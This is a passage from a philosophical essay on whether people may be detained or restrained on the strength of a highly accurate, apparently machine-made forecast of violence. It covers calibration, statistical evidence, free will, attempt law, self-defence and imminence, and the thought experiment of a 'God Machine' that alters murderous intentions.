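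With a threshold of 90%, at most about one in ten of those detained would be harmless, and the share would be somewhat lower because some of the men above the threshold have a 95% or 99% chance of killing. But the threshold does not by itself determine how many dangerous people go free. Suppose 100 men have a 95% chance of killing and 10,000 others have a 5% chance. With a threshold of 91%, the state detains the first group, including about five harmless men, and about 500 men in the second group go on to kill, which is a hundred missed killers for every man wrongly detained. If the second group did not exist, the same threshold would miss nobody. A legislature that set the threshold at 91% in the hope of letting ten dangerous people go for every harmless person detained would get that ratio only by luck.

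Forecasts can also be right on average but unfair to some groups. Suppose half the men rated 90% likely to kill are poor and half are rich, and that 85% of the poor men and 95% of the rich men would kill. The forecaster is calibrated overall but exaggerates the danger from poor men and understates the danger from rich ones. If the state detained all of these men, it would wrongly detain three times as many poor men as rich men. To avoid this, a forecaster has to be calibrated within each group too.

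### When a high probability is weak evidence

Some philosophers think a high probability is not enough for a verdict. Kaiserman explains why with a case in which either Alan or Beatrice must have committed a murder. The only evidence against Alan is that men committed 95% of past murders. Hardly anyone would convict him on that, but many people would convict him on the word of an eyewitness who is right 90% of the time.

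They disagree about what the statistic lacks. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that evidence of guilt should have an appropriate causal connection to the crime. The eyewitness named Alan because she saw him do it, but Alan's guilt did not help produce the statistic about men. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher (2012) ask whether the evidence would have been different if Alan were innocent. The eyewitness would probably have named Beatrice, but the statistic would still have been 95%. Sarah Moss holds that a court must know that the defendant is guilty, which means ruling out the possibility that he is an exception to the statistics.

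Enoch and his colleagues think courts should reject bare statistics mainly because of the incentives they create, not because courts should care about knowledge for its own sake. If courts convicted members of a group because most of them were guilty, a member would have less reason to obey the law, since he could be convicted whatever he did.

That concern applies to prevention because if Martin's temperament and separation are enough to get him detained, he gains nothing by behaving well. Continued monitoring would partly solve this, because the forecast would fall if he stopped drinking or asked his brother for help. But Martin can respond to that incentive only if he knows about it, and the 95% figure is based on the assumption that nobody has told him about the forecast.

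The other three accounts are harder to apply because they mostly concern deciding what has already happened. Roy Sorensen used a causal account of verdicts to reject prepunishment. Under this account, as Kaiserman describes it, a crime can justify a guilty verdict only by helping to cause it. Causes come before their effects, so a crime cannot justify a verdict reached before it.

Kaiserman objects that courts already accept evidence that was not caused by the crime. Suppose a witness testifies that, the day before a murder, the defendant told her he was going to kill the victim. The murder cannot have caused the earlier conversation, but the testimony is good evidence, probably because the defendant's intention led to both the conversation and the murder. Evidence of a future crime can have the same structure. If Algy tells Ben that he means to speed tomorrow, his intention causes both the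 statement and the speeding.

This is a good objection to Sorensen, but the law must require more than a common cause. Martin's temperament may cause both the angry messages the forecaster reads and the later killing. Whatever makes men more violent than women could similarly link Alan's sex to the murder. If any common cause is enough, the test might admit the statistic about men, which it was meant to exclude. Algy's statement is better evidence because the common cause is a decision he has made.

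A forecast based on Martin's own intention to kill would therefore avoid most of these objections. It would be causally connected to the crime. If he were not going to kill Claire, he would probably not have formed the intention, so the evidence would have been different. And he could avoid detention by not deciding to kill her.

Such a forecast would still rely partly on statistics, because predicting whether a man will act on an intention requires some idea of how often people do. Many people who say they will kill someone never try. A stated intention might therefore justify a forecast of only 20%, while a superintelligence might reach 95% from thousands of details about a man who has not decided anything. Lawyers who insist on evidence about the individual may have to accept worse predictions.

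The superintelligence's evidence also may not be "bare statistics". A friend who has known Martin for 20 years judges him partly by what she has seen other people do, but few people would call her opinion a bare statistic. The superintelligence also learned from other people's behaviour, but most of its evidence is about Martin. Moss's objection is probably harder for it to answer than Thomson's, because five in a hundred men like Martin would be exceptions and it could not tell which five.

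### Are predictable choices free?

In *Predictive Evidence and Unpredictable Freedom*, Pundik doubts that the causal and sensitivity accounts can explain why courts reject statistics. He asks why an inference that is too poor for a conviction would be good enough for a prediction, and he thinks the answer lies in free will.

Pundik imagines that Richard has been exposed to radiation that gives people skin blotches and an irresistible urge to attack everyone around them. When Richard arrives at hospital covered in blotches, the staff can reasonably infer that he will attack someone, and they can restrain him. But Pundik thinks a court should not use the blotches to prove that Richard committed an assault earlier that day. That inference works only if the radiation made Richard attack people, and if it did, he did not act freely and is not to blame.

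Most predictions are less certain than that, so Pundik adds a second man, Stephen, whose radiation causes the urge in only 80% of people. Stephen may have some unknown feature that, together with the radiation, makes him attack people, in which case he, like Richard, is not to blame. If he lacks that feature, the radiation has no effect on him and his blotches are misleading evidence. Pundik concludes that in either case a court should not use the blotches to blame him.

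Pundik's explanation is that free actions have no probability. He describes a man, Broyer, standing outside a bank, torn between robbing it and walking away. If the choice is free, even someone who knew everything about Broyer could not estimate what he will do. Once he has robbed the bank, his need for money explains the robbery, but respect for the law would have explained walking away just as well. *Can Self-determined Actions be Predictable?* draws a slightly weaker conclusion from another philosopher's theory, that even if free actions have probabilities, nobody can know them.

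On this view, Martin's case as described so far is impossible, because nobody can truthfully give a free killing a probability of 95%. If he does have a 95% chance of killing Claire, the killing will not be free, and he is more like Richard than like Broyer.

Few philosophers would accept this. Compatibilists think an action can be both predictable and free, and Pundik acknowledges that even most libertarians about free will accept that free actions have probabilities. His view also makes freedom very rare. He allows that someone who drinks coffee every morning may not be doing so freely, and does not think this matters much. It matters more that a murderer who never wavered would not have killed freely, and could be to blame only through some earlier choice he was torn about. The argument about Stephen also assumes that a cause must either compel a person or have no effect on him. Most causes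 of human behaviour do not seem to work that way. Tiredness, for example, makes people more likely to snap at their children without forcing them to.

Even if Pundik is right, his argument does not rule out detaining Martin. Pundik objects to combining prediction with blame, but he accepts prediction as a basis for restraining Richard. If Martin's predictability shows that he would not kill freely, the argument that detention disrespects a free choice is no longer persuasive. Pundik's view would therefore make it easier to justify stopping Martin, although it would also make it harder to punish him for killing Claire.

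### What judges, jurors and the public accept

Few researchers have asked people how high the probability must be. In *Judicial decision thresholds for violence risk management* (2003), Monahan and Eric Silver asked 26 judges how likely a patient must be to commit violence before they would order a short hospital commitment. As a group the judges chose 26%, but they disagreed widely. According to Knighton, Murrie and colleagues, in *How Likely Is “Likely To Reoffend” in Sex Offender Civil Commitment Trials?*, about half the judges would have committed someone with a risk of 8% or less, including 11% who would have done so at 1%. Another 27% would have required a risk of 56%.

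Knighton and colleagues questioned 153 jurors in Texas who had just decided whether to commit sexual offenders after prison. Texas law requires the offender to be "likely" to commit more sexual violence but does not define the word. The researchers asked the jurors whether an offender with a given chance of committing a new sex crime was "likely" to commit one.

| Chance of a new sex crime | Jurors who called the offender "likely" to commit one |
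|---|---|
| 1% | 53.6% |
| 15% | 81.7% |
| 25% | 97.4% |
| 50% | 100% |

More than half the jurors would thus call a crime likely even if it had only a 1% chance of happening. They were presumably thinking more about how bad the crime would be than about how probable it was.

The questions always started at 1% and went up, which may have encouraged low answers. All 14 trials had ended in commitment, so the jurors may also have been defending the verdicts they had just reached. That would help explain why 74% of jurors who had heard a relatively low risk score at trial accepted 1%, compared with 31% of those who had heard a high one. When the defence had called its own expert, 39% accepted 1%, compared with 59% when it had not.

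People's views also depend on which side of the decision they have experienced. In a study by Nicholas Scurich and Richard John that Jellema describes, former psychiatric patients and psychiatrists compared needlessly restraining a hospital patient with failing to restrain one who needed it. The median patient thought one needless restraint was as bad as 141 failures to restrain, while the median psychiatrist thought one failure was as bad as seven needless restraints. Under Kaplan's formula, those answers give a threshold of about 99% for the patients and 12.5% for the psychiatrists. Other surveys have asked people to compare time in a psychiatric hospital with being attacked by a man with a knife, and the answers varied so much that an average would have been misleading.

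Stevenson and Mayson tried to avoid this problem by asking each person to imagine being both the detainee and the victim. Their respondents took jail far more seriously than the Texas jurors seem to have taken commitment, and people who had been in jail or been victims of crime gave similar answers to everyone else. In studies of one widely used risk tool, even the highest-risk defendants had only a 2.5% chance of being arrested for a violent offence within a month. Jailing 40 of them for a month would therefore prevent about one such offence. By the respondents' own values, this would do far more harm than it prevented unless the offence was extremely serious.

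In a survey reported in *Decreased Bi-Partisan Support for Pretrial Detention* (2024), Americans across the political spectrum were less willing to detain people accused of shoplifting or possessing drugs than people accused of robbery or homicide. This supports adjusting the threshold to the seriousness of the crime, although the survey did not measure what probability people would require before detaining someone.

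### Four standards applied to Martin

These arguments suggest four possible standards for locking someone up for a month. We can compare them by considering two other men alongside Martin. Dean has told friends that he will kill his former wife and has bought a knife, but the forecaster gives him only a 30% chance of doing it. Carl has a 95% chance of punching a stranger in a pub this month, but has done nothing yet.

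| Standard | Martin: 95% chance of killing, no steps taken | Dean: 30% chance of killing, has made threats and bought a knife | Carl: 95% chance of a punch, no steps taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| No probability is enough | Free | Free, unless he has already committed a crime | Free |
| A fixed bar of 90% | Detained | Free | Detained |
| A bar that moves with the stakes | Detained | Detained | Free |
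| Probability plus conduct | Free for now | Detained, if 30% is high enough | Free |

One advantage of the first standard is that it does not depend on how good the forecaster is. Duff and Morse would apply something like it to Martin, and a government could not get round it by exaggerating the risk. But even its defenders let the police use force once an attack has begun, and the police are still predicting then, since a man who breaks down a door with a knife in his hand might drop the knife. So the view has to be that no probability is enough until the person has done something. That brings the first standard close to the fourth, though the first requires much more conduct.

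A fixed bar is easier to apply and check, and it avoids the vagueness of ordinary language. Jellema cites an experiment in which jurors reached essentially the same verdicts whether they were told that something must be "very likely" or "extremely likely". But a fixed bar ignores what is at stake. It would put Carl in jail for a month to prevent a punch and let Dean, who is far more dangerous, go free. It might also prevent few killings, because even a very good forecaster would rarely put anyone's chance of killing at 90% until the last moment.

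If the bar depends on the stakes, the state can detain Dean and leave Carl alone. It can also set a much lower bar for a measure that barely burdens Martin, such as a better lock on Claire's door. Jellema estimates that for the treatment centre in his example, a reasonable bar could be anywhere from 9% to 91%, depending on the predicted violence and the length of the detention. He worries that judges with so much freedom would treat similar cases differently, or quietly set a lower bar for groups they fear. He suggests that legislatures could set several bars in advance, for different combinations of harm and restraint, or list the factors that judges must weigh.

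Neither suggestion sets a minimum probability. A legislature could add one by allowing people to be locked up only if they are more likely than not to cause the harm. Washington State already requires a risk above 50% before it commits sexual offenders after prison. If the forecaster is calibrated, most of the people in custody under this rule would otherwise have hurt someone. But the rule would leave Dean free, along with a man who has a 40% chance of blowing up a train. That may be acceptable if the police can watch these men closely, but it is hard to defend if they cannot.

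Ferzan and Slobogin favour different forms of the fourth standard, probability plus conduct. The conduct requirement has to be justified by the fair chance to avoid detention that Hart wanted people to have, and by the state responding to something the person chose to do. Conduct often improves the forecast too, but that can't be the whole reason for requiring it, because the 30% forecast already takes account of Dean's threats and knife.

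For this reason, the fourth standard seems the best of the four for custody, as long as a guard or a locked door can keep Claire safe in the meantime. Otherwise, waiting for Martin to act first would risk her life. It also matters which step the authorities wait for, since he might buy a knife three weeks before he goes to her door or ten minutes before.

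## How close to the act should the intervention come?

If Martin buys a knife on the 1st of the month, follows Claire home on the 20th and forces her door on the 28th, the police could stop him on any of those days. Criminal law already has to decide when preparation becomes an attempt, because in most countries attempting a crime is a crime, while preparing for one usually isn't.

### Where preparation ends

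Under American federal law, a person attempts a crime if he intends it and takes a "substantial step" towards it that goes beyond mere preparation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Attempt*. The phrase comes from the Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on. Greene lists steps that can count under the Code, including following the intended victim, lying in wait for her, and unlawfully entering the building where the crime is to happen. Having the tools for the crime can also count, but only if the person could have no lawful use for them in the circumstances, so a kitchen knife would rarely qualify.

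Under an older test, a person is guilty of an attempt only if they came dangerously close to finishing the crime. In *People v. Rizzo* (1927), four men, two of them armed, drove around the Bronx looking for a payroll clerk they meant to rob. They had not found him when police arrested them, and New York's highest court overturned Rizzo's conviction because the men had never come near enough to robbing anyone. Under the Model Penal Code they would probably have been guilty, since searching for the victim can be a substantial step.

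An act counts as a criminal attempt in English law only if it is "more than merely preparatory", and courts have sometimes read this strictly. In *R v Geddes* (1996), a teacher found a stranger in the boys' lavatories of a school. The man's rucksack held a large kitchen knife, rope and masking tape. The Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for attempted false imprisonment because he had not yet approached any pupil.

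Applied to a man who plans to stab his former wife at her home, the main tests give very different answers:

| Test | What it asks | When he probably becomes guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial step | Has he done something that strongly confirms his intention? | When he follows her or waits outside |
| Probable desistance | Would he probably have gone through with it if nobody had interrupted? | Whenever a court can be sure of that |
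| Dangerous proximity | How little is left to do? | When he is at her door, or only once she is within reach |
| *Res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") | Could his conduct have any other purpose? | When he breaks in with the knife |

Ferzan explains in *Defending Imminence* (2004) that the Model Penal Code's test is meant to find evidence that the person really intends to commit the crime, while the proximity test is meant to leave him time to change his mind. A very good forecaster would make such evidence less important, but the only way to give Martin more time to change his mind would be to wait.

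The Model Penal Code also lets a person escape conviction after a substantial step if he completely and voluntarily gives up the crime. He has to prove this on the balance of probabilities, and it does not count if he turned back because the crime had become harder or he was more likely to be caught. English law has no such defence. If a machine in the United States locked Claire's door as Martin reached for the handle, he could hardly prove that he would have turned back voluntarily. The earlier the machine intervened, the less chance he would have to turn back.

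### Is an arrest for attempt already prepunishment?

Greene thinks attempt law shows that prepunishment already exists. He compares two stories. In the first, precogs report that John is plotting to murder his former wife, Joan, and officers arrest him at his apartment for "future murder". In the second, his friends report the same plot, detectives follow him, and they arrest him for attempted murder as he approaches her house with a gun. In both stories, the officers intervene because John would otherwise have killed Joan. Greene calls it prepunishment if a court then punishes John for what he would have done and treats the drive to her house only as evidence.

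He finds several signs that the law sometimes works this way. A man who gives up his plan goes free, which makes sense if the court cares about what he would have done. The Model Penal Code generally grades an attempt as seriously as the finished crime, even though the substantial step may have hurt nobody. Courts also do not convict people of both a murder and the attempt to commit it, although in most American states they can convict someone of both a crime and the conspiracy to commit it.

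Greene accepts that none of this is decisive. A court might think that a man who turned back did wrong but no longer needs punishing. Greene claims only that some convictions fit his reading better than the alternative, particularly where courts use the probable desistance test. That seems right, but it gives little support to detaining Martin. John's drive to the house may be evidence of what he would have done next, but he also chose to make it, and he could have avoided arrest by staying at home. Even in the first story John is already plotting, whereas Martin has decided nothing, so a court that punished Martin would be going much further than any attempt law Greene describes.

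### The last act

The legal philosophers Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan agree that attempt law often punishes people for what they would have done, and they think it should stop doing so. In their view, a person does nothing culpable until he creates a risk of harm that he believes he can no longer take back. If Martin stands over Claire with a raised knife, he can still lower it, so they would blame him for trying to kill her only once he strikes.

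In *Risk and Inchoate Crimes*, Alexander and Ferzan (2011) argue that a person who intends a crime can still change his mind. His intention also depends on conditions he may never have spelled out. Martin, for example, might mean to kill Claire but not in front of her sister. Nobody can be sure what circumstances a person will face when the time comes, and those could make the act better or worse. People also waver, so a court would have to decide whether a man who was determined for five minutes is as culpable as one who was determined for a month.

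Many people will think this draws the line far too late. A man holding a knife over a sleeping woman seems to have wronged her already, whatever he does next. Alexander and Ferzan can reply that he might slip, or that she might wake up terrified, so he has already imposed some risk on her. But this reply makes him culpable for the wrong thing, since the worst part of his conduct is surely that he is there to kill her.

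Crimes that a person can call off remotely are also awkward for the view that people are culpable only for risks they can no longer take back. Suppose a man plants a bomb with a week's delay and keeps a phone that can disarm it. He can still take back the risk unless the phone fails, so his culpability during that week would depend on how reliable the phone is.

In *Criminal Attempts*, Gideon Yaffe defends drawing the line earlier. On his "guiding commitment view", an intention commits a person to carrying out the crime, and he is trying to commit it once that commitment guides what he does. A man following his former wife home to kill her could therefore be guilty of an attempt well before the last act. This view fits ordinary judgements better, although it requires courts to know a good deal about what was guiding him.

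Alexander and Ferzan think that punishment must wait for the last act, but that the police need not. Their view would be intolerable if the police had to wait too. They argue that punishing someone for an unfinished crime is a form of prevention, and that prevention needs its own justification. In *Danger* (2011), they base that justification on the ethics of self-defence.

### The culpable aggressor

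Ferzan begins with a man who points a gun at someone and says he is going to kill them. If the victim shoots first, the gunman can't complain that he might have missed or changed his mind. By threatening the victim, he has given up his right not to be stopped. Ferzan contrasts him with a man who is pushed down a well and will crush the person at the bottom. The falling man has done nothing to lose any right. If the person at the bottom may kill him, it is only because it is unfair to expect people to value a stranger's life above their own.

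Ferzan argues that a person who begins a course of criminal conduct gives the state a right to stop him. He must intend harm, or be willing to risk it without justification, and he must do something to carry it out. Under her proposal, an independent fact-finder would have to establish both, and that he still plans to finish the crime. Ferzan tentatively favours requiring proof of these findings beyond reasonable doubt. An agency would then supervise him to prevent that particular crime, perhaps by restricting where he goes or what he owns. It would have to review the supervision at set times and end it once someone showed that he no longer intended any harm.

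Dean, who has threatened to kill his former wife and bought a knife, would probably qualify if he bought it to kill her. Martin would not, because he has neither formed an intention nor acted on one, so for the state he is more like the man falling down the well.

Ferzan's case for requiring an act is weaker than her case for requiring an intention. She says legality requires an act, because police who could intervene on mere intentions might abuse the power. This worry, like Slobogin's about officials acting on a whim, has little force if the forecaster is benevolent and can tell when someone has made up his mind. In her 2004 article, she also argues that a new intention is hard to distinguish from a passing fancy, but this becomes less of a problem as forecasters improve.

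This account is also in some tension with the view that nobody is culpable before the last act. Ferzan sees the difficulty and cites Alexander's answer that a malicious intention does not make someone guilty, but once the danger is high enough, it does take away his standing to object to force. On this view, Dean does not yet deserve punishment, but he cannot reasonably complain if the police take his knife.

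Steinhoff (2015), in *Shortcomings of and Alternatives to the Rights-Forfeiture Theory of Justified Self-Defense*, objects that losing a right is never enough to make force permissible. He thinks a culpable aggressor loses his right even against unnecessary force. If so, Ferzan's theory can explain why supervision does not wrong Dean, but not why the state must not supervise him more than necessary. The obvious explanation is that needless restraint does harm for no benefit, but this requires weighing harms against benefits, which rights theorists often hope to avoid.

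### Does imminence matter in itself?

Most American states allow people to use force in self-defence only against an imminent attack. Under Delaware's law, for example, a person "need not wait until he is struck by an impending blow". The Model Penal Code is slightly looser. It permits force that is "immediately necessary" on the present occasion, so a victim may disable an attacker who is leaving to fetch reinforcements.

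In *Self-Defense Without Imminence*, Allhoff (2019) argues for dropping the imminence requirement when force is necessary. The requirement would forbid a victim to strike early even if that were her only way to survive. The criminal law scholar Paul Robinson had made the point with the example of a kidnapper who tells his captive that he will kill him in a week. Each morning, when the kidnapper brings food, the captive has a chance to kill him and escape. Hardly anyone thinks the captive must wait until the last morning.

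On this view, imminence is only rough evidence that the attack will happen and that the victim has no other way to escape it. The problem is most serious for women who kill violent partners. Judy Norman's husband had beaten her for years and forced her into prostitution. She shot him while he slept, and in 1989 North Carolina's Supreme Court held that she was not entitled to have the jury consider self-defence. *While Dangers Gather*, an article on such cases, criticises courts for looking only at the moment of the killing and not at the events leading up to it.

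Ferzan agrees that both the captive and Judy Norman could be justified in killing, but her reason is that the kidnapper is already wronging his captive by holding him, and that a woman who cannot escape her husband is also a hostage. Neither case therefore shows that people may kill because of a future attack alone.

Ferzan tests whether necessity is enough to justify striking first by imagining a man who is having an affair with his friend's wife. The friend is jealous, always armed and quick to shoot, and he will certainly find out. The lover is slow with a gun, so his only chance of surviving is to shoot first, while the friend still likes him. If necessity were enough, he would be allowed to. Ferzan thinks that view confuses defending oneself with merely preferring oneself. In her view, an imminent attack matters because it is an act of aggression, and only aggression gives people a right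 to strike back.

In *Preempting Oneself*, Katz (1999) discusses a case of Robert Nozick's that supports Ferzan up to a point. One country is growing stronger and might attack its neighbour within ten years. Another has started the countdown on a device that will either conquer its neighbour or do nothing, depending on chance. The neighbour may strike first only in the second case, even if the probability of conquest is the same in both. So the difference can't lie in how likely the harm is.

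The second country has already made the wrongful choice and left the rest to chance, while the first still has a choice to make. Harm is usually imminent when a country has made such a choice, but the choice seems to be what matters, not how soon the harm will come. If the countdown lasted five years, the neighbour could still attack the device today, assuming there was no gentler way to stop it.

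The fact that a person has not yet chosen to do harm does not rule out every early intervention. Suppose Claire is leaving for a month at a remote research station, Martin has a place on the same boat, and the forecaster gives a 95% chance that he will kill her there. The quay is the last place where anyone can stop him. Few people would insist on letting him board, though he has not chosen to harm anyone. But if the only way to keep him off the boat were to shoot him, most would refuse. Whether Martin has made a wrongful choice therefore affects how much others may do to him, and it matters more for lethal force than for a mild restriction.

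### The value of waiting

If imminence matters mostly because it brings certainty and removes alternatives, a protector should wait as long as it is safe to do so. A simple calculation shows how safe waiting has to be.

Take 100 people, of whom 60 will commit a serious harm if nobody intervenes. Restraining a person early costs 1 unit, roughly the burden of a month in custody, and always works. Each harm that happens costs 50. Stopping someone at the last moment costs only 0.2, but it fails with probability q. Restraining everyone early therefore costs 100. Waiting costs nothing for the 40 people who would never act, so its total cost is

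60 × (0.2 + 50q)

| Chance that late intervention fails (q) | Harms that still happen, on average | Total cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 312 |
| 5% | 3 | 162 |
| 2.9% | 1.8 | about 100 |
| 1% | 0.6 | 42 |
| 0.1% | 0.06 | 15 |

Waiting is better if last-moment intervention fails less than about 2.9% of the time, so a protector that almost never fails at that point has much less reason to act early than an ordinary police force. Better forecasting does not reverse this. Even if 95 of the 100 were going to act, the loss from waiting would be only about 24 at a failure rate of 0.1%.

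For murder, the protector has to be far more reliable. If Claire's death is a thousand times as bad as a month in custody, waiting for Martin is better only if late intervention fails less than about once in 1,170 attempts. For a man with a 1% chance of killing someone, late intervention could fail nearly 10% of the time and waiting would still be better, because he will probably never make an attempt. So the less likely people are to do harm, the easier it is to justify leaving them alone and relying on ordinary locks and guards.

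The calculation leaves out how waiting affects the person in danger. In 1865 a Kentucky court ruled that a man with a determined enemy did not have to "endure the agony of impending death", and allowed him to strike first. Suppose each of the 100 people threatens one victim, who knows about it. At a failure rate of 0.1%, waiting stops being worthwhile if the harm from each victim's fear exceeds 0.85, slightly less than the harm of a month in custody. A month spent expecting a former partner to come and kill her could easily be that bad for Claire. She might be much less afraid if she trusted the lock, but she would need time to trust it, and a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may not reassure her when her life depends on it.

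Some harms can't be stopped safely at the last moment. An attacker with a knife has to reach his victim, but a poisoner can post a parcel and a terrorist can release a pathogen in a crowded station within seconds. Ferzan describes how defenders of the 2003 invasion of Iraq used this argument, claiming that by the time an attack with such weapons was imminent, it would be too late to stop. The invaders found no such weapons. That is a strong reason to distrust claims about secret preparations, but it does not make the argument wrong when the evidence is good. If a release would kill a thousand people, early restraint becomes the better choice once late intervention fails more than about once in a million times. For such crimes it makes sense to step in at the preparation stage, as Britain's terrorism laws do.

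Waiting also requires the protector to know when Martin leaves home, where he is going and what he is carrying, perhaps for the whole month. An early forecast needs plenty of information too, so the surveillance that waiting adds is the closer watch on the 100 people already picked out. If being followed everywhere is nearly as bad as being locked up, the advantage of waiting mostly disappears, though most people would presumably choose to be followed. A machine that controls locks all over a city would also have power over everyone else, which holding Martin in a single cell does not require.

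Waiting also harms Martin himself. If the machine waits until he breaks in with a knife, he will have committed a serious crime. At 1 unit of harm per month, a ten-year sentence for attempted murder counts as 120, far more than the month in custody he avoided. Philosophers disagree about whether deserved punishment counts as a harm at all. But a forecaster that gives weight to Martin's welfare has some reason not to wait until he attempts murder, particularly if a conversation a week earlier would have changed his mind.

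### Letting people choose but blocking the harm

In *Is a Good God Logically Possible?* (2019), the philosopher James Sterba argues for late intervention while asking why God, if there is one, allows terrible crimes. A traditional answer is that people need the freedom to choose between good and evil. Sterba points out that a just state also values freedom, yet restricts murderers' freedom to protect the much more important freedom of their victims. God could do the same without interfering with anyone's inner choices. A murderer could decide to kill and begin to carry out his plan, and God would block only the gravest consequences, leaving people to deal with lesser wrongs themselves. Since terrible crimes do succeed, Sterba concludes that no all-powerful and perfectly good God exists.

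One reply draws on Richard Swinburne's argument that people have serious responsibility for each other only if they can really hurt each other. If everyone knew that no knife would ever reach its victim, Martin could decide only whether to make an ugly gesture. He could not seriously intend to kill Claire, because nobody can intend to do what he is sure is impossible.

The reply is right that reliable protection changes the choice once people know about it. But if that counted against stopping particular murders, it would also be a reason for bodyguards to let some assassins succeed so that the choice stays meaningful, and nobody thinks they should. An assassin is still morally responsible when a bodyguard disarms him. Martin would also still have other serious choices to make, since he could lie to Claire, turn her friends against her or leave her in peace.

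Sterba's argument is harder to apply to a protector with limited powers than to God, who would never fail at the last moment and would not need cameras or control of anyone's front door. Given the weights used for Claire, even a superintelligence that stopped 99 murderers in 100 would fail too often to justify waiting in Martin's case.

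## May the machine remove the ability to choose the harmful act?

A machine that could change Martin's decision to go to Claire's house would not have to rely on the lock on her front door to save her life. In 2012 the philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson imagined a computer that could do this, called the God Machine. They doubted that anyone would build it in the foreseeable future, but they wanted to find out whether people who recoil from the idea have a good reason to.

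### What the God Machine does

Their original paper, which Vagena (2018) translated into Greek as *Ηθική Ενίσχυση, Ελευθερία και το Μηχάνημα του Θεού*, describes an imagined 2050 in which scientists have altered people's genes so that a computer can read and control individual brain cells from outside. The computer monitors everyone's thoughts, beliefs, desires and intentions, and can change them within nanoseconds without anyone noticing.

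The machine intervenes only to stop very serious wrongs, not small lies or infidelity. When a man intends to murder someone and will certainly do it, the machine changes his mind. He feels revulsion at the thought of killing an innocent person and attributes the feeling to his moral education. People know that the machine exists and suspect that it intervenes, but nobody knows how often.

*Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu, 2016) describes a machine that can intervene slightly earlier, when someone is about to decide, or has just decided, to commit murder, torture or rape. The person then either changes their mind or forgets about it.

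Neither version of the machine needs a forecast made weeks ahead. The machine does nothing to Martin while he is undecided, and the five men in a hundred who would never have killed would probably never trigger it. Martin spends no time in custody and commits no crime, and Claire never finds him at her door. Anyone who objects has to explain why losing one decision to kill would be so bad for Martin.

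The 2012 paper is less clear about consent. Savulescu and Persson think people who connect themselves voluntarily keep their autonomy because they bind themselves in advance, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could safely hear the Sirens. Children would start out connected and could disconnect as adults. But criminals would rarely volunteer, so the authorities would have to connect some adults by force. Savulescu and Persson accept that this would reduce those people's autonomy, but argue that other people's lives and basic rights matter more.

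These rules are hard to reconcile. If the machine monitors every human being, it is unclear what an adult gains by disconnecting. If disconnecting works, the machine will miss people like Martin. He has no criminal record, so the forecast would be the only reason to connect him. Connecting him by force would be a preventive intervention against someone who has done nothing, and it might last for the rest of his life.

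### Frankfurt's device and the locked room

Persson and Savulescu's defence starts from a thought experiment that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt published in 1969. Black wants Jones to do a certain thing and can make him do it, but would rather not intervene unless he has to. He waits to see what Jones decides. Jones decides for his own reasons to do it, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have avoided doing it, yet he seems as responsible as he would be if Black had never existed.

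In Persson and Savulescu's version, a device in your brain would force you to decide rightly if you were about to decide wrongly, but you decide rightly without its help. They think you deserve as much praise as someone without the device, because responsibility depends on what actually led to your decision, not on what would have happened otherwise.

The bioethicist John Harris compares losing the ability to choose a harmful act to staying in a room without knowing that it is locked, an example that goes back to John Locke. Harris says you would not be free to leave. Persson and Savulescu agree, but say that you still stay freely. They add a version in which you have no idea whether the door is locked and could check, but don't bother because you want to stay. They argue that it would be strange if whether you stay freely depended on something you freely chose not to find out.

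That seems right about the person who wants to stay, but libertarians about free will have a well-known reply to Frankfurt. His device has to detect that you are about to choose wrongly before you choose. If some earlier sign guarantees the wrong choice, the example assumes that choices are determined, and libertarians already think determined choices are unfree. If the sign doesn't guarantee it, you could still have chosen otherwise. The 2012 machine avoids this problem by waiting until the intention exists, but then people can still choose to kill, and they lose only the ability to carry it out.

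Frankfurt's argument also covers only the people whom the machine leaves alone, and it shows at most that the machine would not spoil their good choices. Persson and Savulescu don't claim that Martin refrains freely if he decides to kill Claire and the machine changes his mind. They argue instead that her life is worth more than his freedom to take it.

Even people who refrain by themselves might not know that they had. Garry Young, in *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment* (2020), argues that people could no longer justifiably praise others, or themselves, for holding back from grossly immoral acts. If Martin were furious on Friday and calm on Saturday, he could not tell whether he had controlled his temper or the machine had done it for him. Few people expect praise for not committing murder, but a man who is frightened of his own temper has good reason to want to know whether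 he controlled it, and he could find out only if the machine stopped working in secret.

### Free to fall

Harris first raised his main objection in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010). He took it from *Paradise Lost*, in which God says that he made humans "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris thinks the ability to stand is worthless without the freedom to fall. In *How Narrow the Strait!* (2014), he adds that Frankfurt's example doesn't address his objection, because "the issue is not praiseworthiness; it is liberty".

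In *Moral Bio-Enhancement, Freedom, Value, And The Parity Principle*, Jonathan Pugh distinguishes two meanings of "free to fall", the freedom to do wrong and the freedom to choose to do wrong. In Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*, doctors condition a violent young man, Alex, to feel sick whenever he begins to form a violent intention. Pugh argues that this takes away Alex's freedom to act violently but not his freedom to choose violence. A different treatment could change his emotions so that he never chose violence at all. The philosopher Christoph Bublitz thinks that people ought to block a murder but that interfering with the choice itself is deeply problematic.

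Harris separates choice and action less sharply. Pugh suggests interpreting him as claiming that people are fully responsible only if their choices make a real difference to the world. With the God Machine running, Claire survives whether or not Martin decides to spare her. But people can be responsible for choices that make no difference. A woman who dives in to save a drowning child deserves credit even if a lifeguard she hasn't seen would otherwise have saved him.

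Harris gives better examples in *Moral Blindness* (2016). In one, officials secretly cancel your passport. You never try to travel, so you never find out. But you were proud of the passport and reassured by having it, and Harris thinks it would be odd to say you have lost nothing. In another, a seriously ill man has been hoarding painkillers in case he wants to end his life, and the God Machine replaces them with sugar pills. In a third, the machine erases Harris's Italian while he sleeps, and he dies without needing to speak it again.

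These examples show that people can lose things worth having, such as a passport or a language, without noticing or ever trying to use them. Suppose instead that a man keeps poison to kill his wife, and someone secretly replaces it with sugar. He too has lost an option without knowing it, but hardly anyone would think he has a complaint. The sick man's painkillers are different because he has a claim to decide about his own death. Harris therefore gives people a good reason to fear a machine that removes options in general, but much less reason to regret losing the option to murder.

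Harris also objects that the machine would stop people learning from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu reply that people could still learn from petty theft and tax evasion. They cite Ivan Karamazov, who tells his brother in Dostoevsky's novel about a couple who abuse their small daughter, and asks why anyone should know good and evil if a child must suffer for it. This is a good reply because a murderer may learn something from killing, but the harm falls on the victim, who learns nothing.

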